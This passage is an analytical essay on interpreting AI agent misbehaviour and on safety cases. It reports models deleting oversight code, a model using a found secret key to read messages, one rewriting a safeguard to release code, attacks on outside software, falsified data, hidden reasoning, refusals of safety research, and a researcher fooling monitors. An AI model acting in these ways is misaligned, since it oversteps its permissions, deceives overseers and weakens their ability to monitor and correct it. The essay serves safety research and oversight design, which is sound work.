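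OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's evaluations had missed, which led OpenAI to pause access to it. OpenAI notes that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If that caused the failures, checking each action separately could miss problems that build up over many steps, and one of OpenAI's remedies was to monitor whole transcripts. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and gave users more control, so fewer failures afterwards would not show that this explanation was right.

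### A model that deletes its oversight code

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* opens with a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been trying to speed up the program without realising what the code was for. If so, it should be enough to add a simple filter that recognises destructive commands by their wording and blocks them until a user approves. But a model that deleted the code on purpose would find a command the filter doesn't recognise, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

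How sure must the company be that the model was confused before it relies on the filter? Suppose the strong safeguards cost C and always work, while the filter costs almost nothing and works only on a confused model. Let L be the damage a deliberate saboteur would do by getting round the filter, and q the probability that the deletion was deliberate. The strong safeguards are worth their cost if

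q × L > C, or q > C / L.

If the damage would be 20 times the cost, the company should rely on the filter only if q is below 5%. A negative result from a test that exposes 95% of saboteurs is just enough, because it lowers q from 50% to 4.8% by the formula in the type-checker case. If the damage would be 100 times the cost, the test would have to expose about 99% of saboteurs.

Investigators seldom know what share of saboteurs a test exposes, but the post suggests a way to practise on cases with known answers. Researchers create two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and check whether an investigation incriminates only the first. In a rough trial, two models were asked to pay back a friend. One had secret instructions to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The other did the task honestly, and the researchers then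 edited its record so that the friend's address contained the wrong letter throughout. Testing many such pairs would let researchers estimate how often an investigation catches saboteurs and how often it falsely accuses honest models.

Real incidents add practical requirements. Investigators can rerun an incident with one thing changed only if the company kept at least the transcript and a copy of the files. Even then, the model may have used outside services that have since changed. Monitoring also has to produce few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work.

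### Motive in METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

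According to METR, agents given hard tasks routinely deceive people or overstep limits, and their motive is to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It based this on real incidents, the incentives created by companies' training, companies' attempts to provoke failures, and experiments on models trained to misbehave. It gave little weight to scenarios built to demonstrate misalignment.

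METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that wished to remain anonymous. In 25 incidents, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

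These numbers don't measure how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and kept those it considered most interesting, and companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. Finding no power-seeking is also weaker evidence than finding cheating, because capability tests give an agent a hard task and probably few opportunities to gain lasting power. They would mostly reveal the first motive even if an agent had both.

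The attack on Hugging Face two months later was an unplanned test of METR's explanation. Agents with impossible tasks took extreme measures, mainly to pass, as the explanation would predict. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help others. Some agents also altered their transcripts, though apparently only in small trials, so relying on transcripts is riskier than it seemed from the 44 incidents.

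METR checks the companies from outside, but its severity scores also need checking. A program running on Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the incidents within each severity level, and seven of those incidents came from that model's own system card. METR has published its scoring rules, prompts and scores, so others can repeat the grading.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts several explanations from Anthropic's cards. In one case, testers inserted false, damaging claims about Anthropic into real search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 then made up results of its own. This looked like an attempt to protect its maker. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the claims for a *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads, and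 that it had learned in training to ignore such attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research, such as work on making AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves. Anthropic examined similar cases and suggested that the model may have taken the requests as attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

In both cases, the innocent explanation came from the company that made the model. Outsiders could check the first by inserting false claims about an unrelated company. If the model makes up results just as often for that company, it is probably not protecting Anthropic. Anthropic's explanation for Claude Mythos Preview is less reassuring. According to Anthropic, the model's drive to complete users' goals outweighed the risks, so it used methods they would not have approved. Like METR's account, this implies more such behaviour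 wherever a task is hard.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly attributes misbehaviour in coding to a mix of overeagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. To compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model produce a new final turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to explain by chance.

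OpenAI's published examples fit the explanation. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret key and used it to read messages. When another user asked it to release unreviewed code, it rewrote the safeguard that was blocking the release. Both actions helped carry out the request, but OpenAI inferred the motive from Astra's chains of thought, which can omit considerations that affected its actions.

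Severity ratings on OpenAI's scale also depend on motive. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The same action is rated severity 4 if it is part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, but a model with such a plan would have the most reason to keep it out of its chain of thought.

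AISI came closer to testing the explanation with an intervention. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The explanation that Astra reads instructions permissively predicts such a drop.

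In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, the chains of thought show that Astra always considered what was in scope and often attacked anyway. It also sometimes asked for permission and went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had recognised them as automated. This looks more like a decision to proceed despite doubt than a misunderstanding. Astra may also have attacked because it correctly judged the targets to be simulated, and AISI is running further experiments to find out.

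Another OpenAI test shows that the same remedy may work better for one model than for another. In simulated office work, OpenAI gave the models a policy explaining when to ask for approval. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, so Sol had probably made them largely because it was unsure what it was allowed to do. Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data did not fall. Clearer rules may therefore do little to reduce Astra's remaining failures.

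Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined Astra. In a simulated study of AI model welfare, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It did so in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm model welfare, although the original rate would have produced about 34 cases. Astra may have falsified data because it thought this would help the models, or the warning may have reminded it to be accurate. Testing a warning about a different kind of harm would help distinguish these explanations. Apollo had only three days, and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

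Explanations based on Astra's chain of thought deserve less trust than similar explanations of earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt altered Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that AISI found Astra could, in this way, solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought.

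### Where an explanation stands in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case has to include an explanation of how the results support the conclusion, so critics can challenge a particular step.

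Suppose a company wants to let an agent edit its code without a person approving every change. Its argument might run as follows:

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent oversteps only when its instructions leave a limit unstated | Serious violations disappear when testers state the limit | The agent violates a stated limit |
| The company's instructions state every limit that matters | Staff review the instructions and permissions | The agent can reach a system that nobody listed |
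| Serious violations will therefore be rare | The agent behaves well on past tasks | It behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| A monitor will catch the remaining violations | The monitor catches planted sabotage | The agent can hide its actions from the monitor |

The behavioural explanation is the first step, and the company uses it to apply the test results to its own code, where nobody has measured the attack rate. The two attacks in AISI's tests under the stricter instructions would invalidate this step as written for Astra. The company could replace "only" with "mainly", but would then have to show that it can tolerate the exceptions. At a rate of 0.4%, there would be about 40 attacks in 10,000 similar tasks. Further training could also invalidate the step, because it may change what the agent responds to.

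Two steps in a safety assessment can look independent but fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the explanation is wrong and a 10% chance that the monitor fails. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. But if analysts took the explanation from the chain of thought and the monitor reads the same text, misleading reasoning could make both fail, and the chance of both could be as high as 10%. A monitor that checks actions, or an explanation tested by interventions, would make the safety case stronger.

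OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

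Some of the guidelines rest on the claim that rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks makes them more likely to misbehave. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends cleaning the training data and penalising such exploits. This is plausible, but Anthropic's search through its own training found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so these measures may not prevent every kind of incident. OpenAI invites comments on the guidelines, but an outside check of the claim would require training comparable models with and without the rewarded exploits.

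Other recommendations are meant to preserve evidence for later explanations. Under the guidelines, companies should store transcripts where agents can't alter them. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to write reasoning that scores well. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so a company would need a separate argument before letting staff or customers use the model.

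### How much weight an explanation can bear

Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team think that a partial understanding of a model can be very useful, but that interpretability is weak at giving complete or precise explanations. So they don't rely on it to prove that a model is free of deception, and would rather gather enough evidence to show that a model acted deceptively in a particular case. This is easier, as it was in the audits, where one transcript could confirm sabotage but none could rule it out.

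Some researchers have hoped to reverse-engineer networks so completely that they could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model is aligned. A complete description of a network would include even a plan that tests miss because its trigger never comes up. This is still far off, since even the small Sokoban network had 21 channels that nobody could label. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises another difficulty, which it credits mostly to Jack Lindsey. One circuit in a model may drive an action while another represents the action as wrong, so an analyst could describe both correctly and still not know whether to call the action deliberate.

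Sceptics can argue that companies should instead rely on behavioural tests and on safeguards that work whatever the cause of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates them in several ways. One test of Astra supports this approach. OpenAI told the model to sabotage the company's systems and hide what it was doing, and a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt without needing to know the motive.

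Some behaviour is harmful only because of its cause. If a model does poor safety research, a monitor that checks only its actions can't distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. Safeguards can also fail. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic took the place of a model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A company has to decide what kind of opponent its safeguards must withstand, and that depends partly on what it believes about the model's motives.

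Explanations are therefore better grounds for adding a safeguard than for removing one. A common objection is that no company would withdraw a profitable model because of an investigation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* replies that there are many options in between, such as accepting a less useful model in return for closer monitoring, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power. These measures need less certainty than a withdrawal does. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that its model is misaligned, and then finds evidence 20 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a confused one. The probability rises to

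(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) = 0.17.

Most people would still consider confusion more likely, but 17% is well above the 5% at which strong safeguards were justified in the example of the deleted oversight code.
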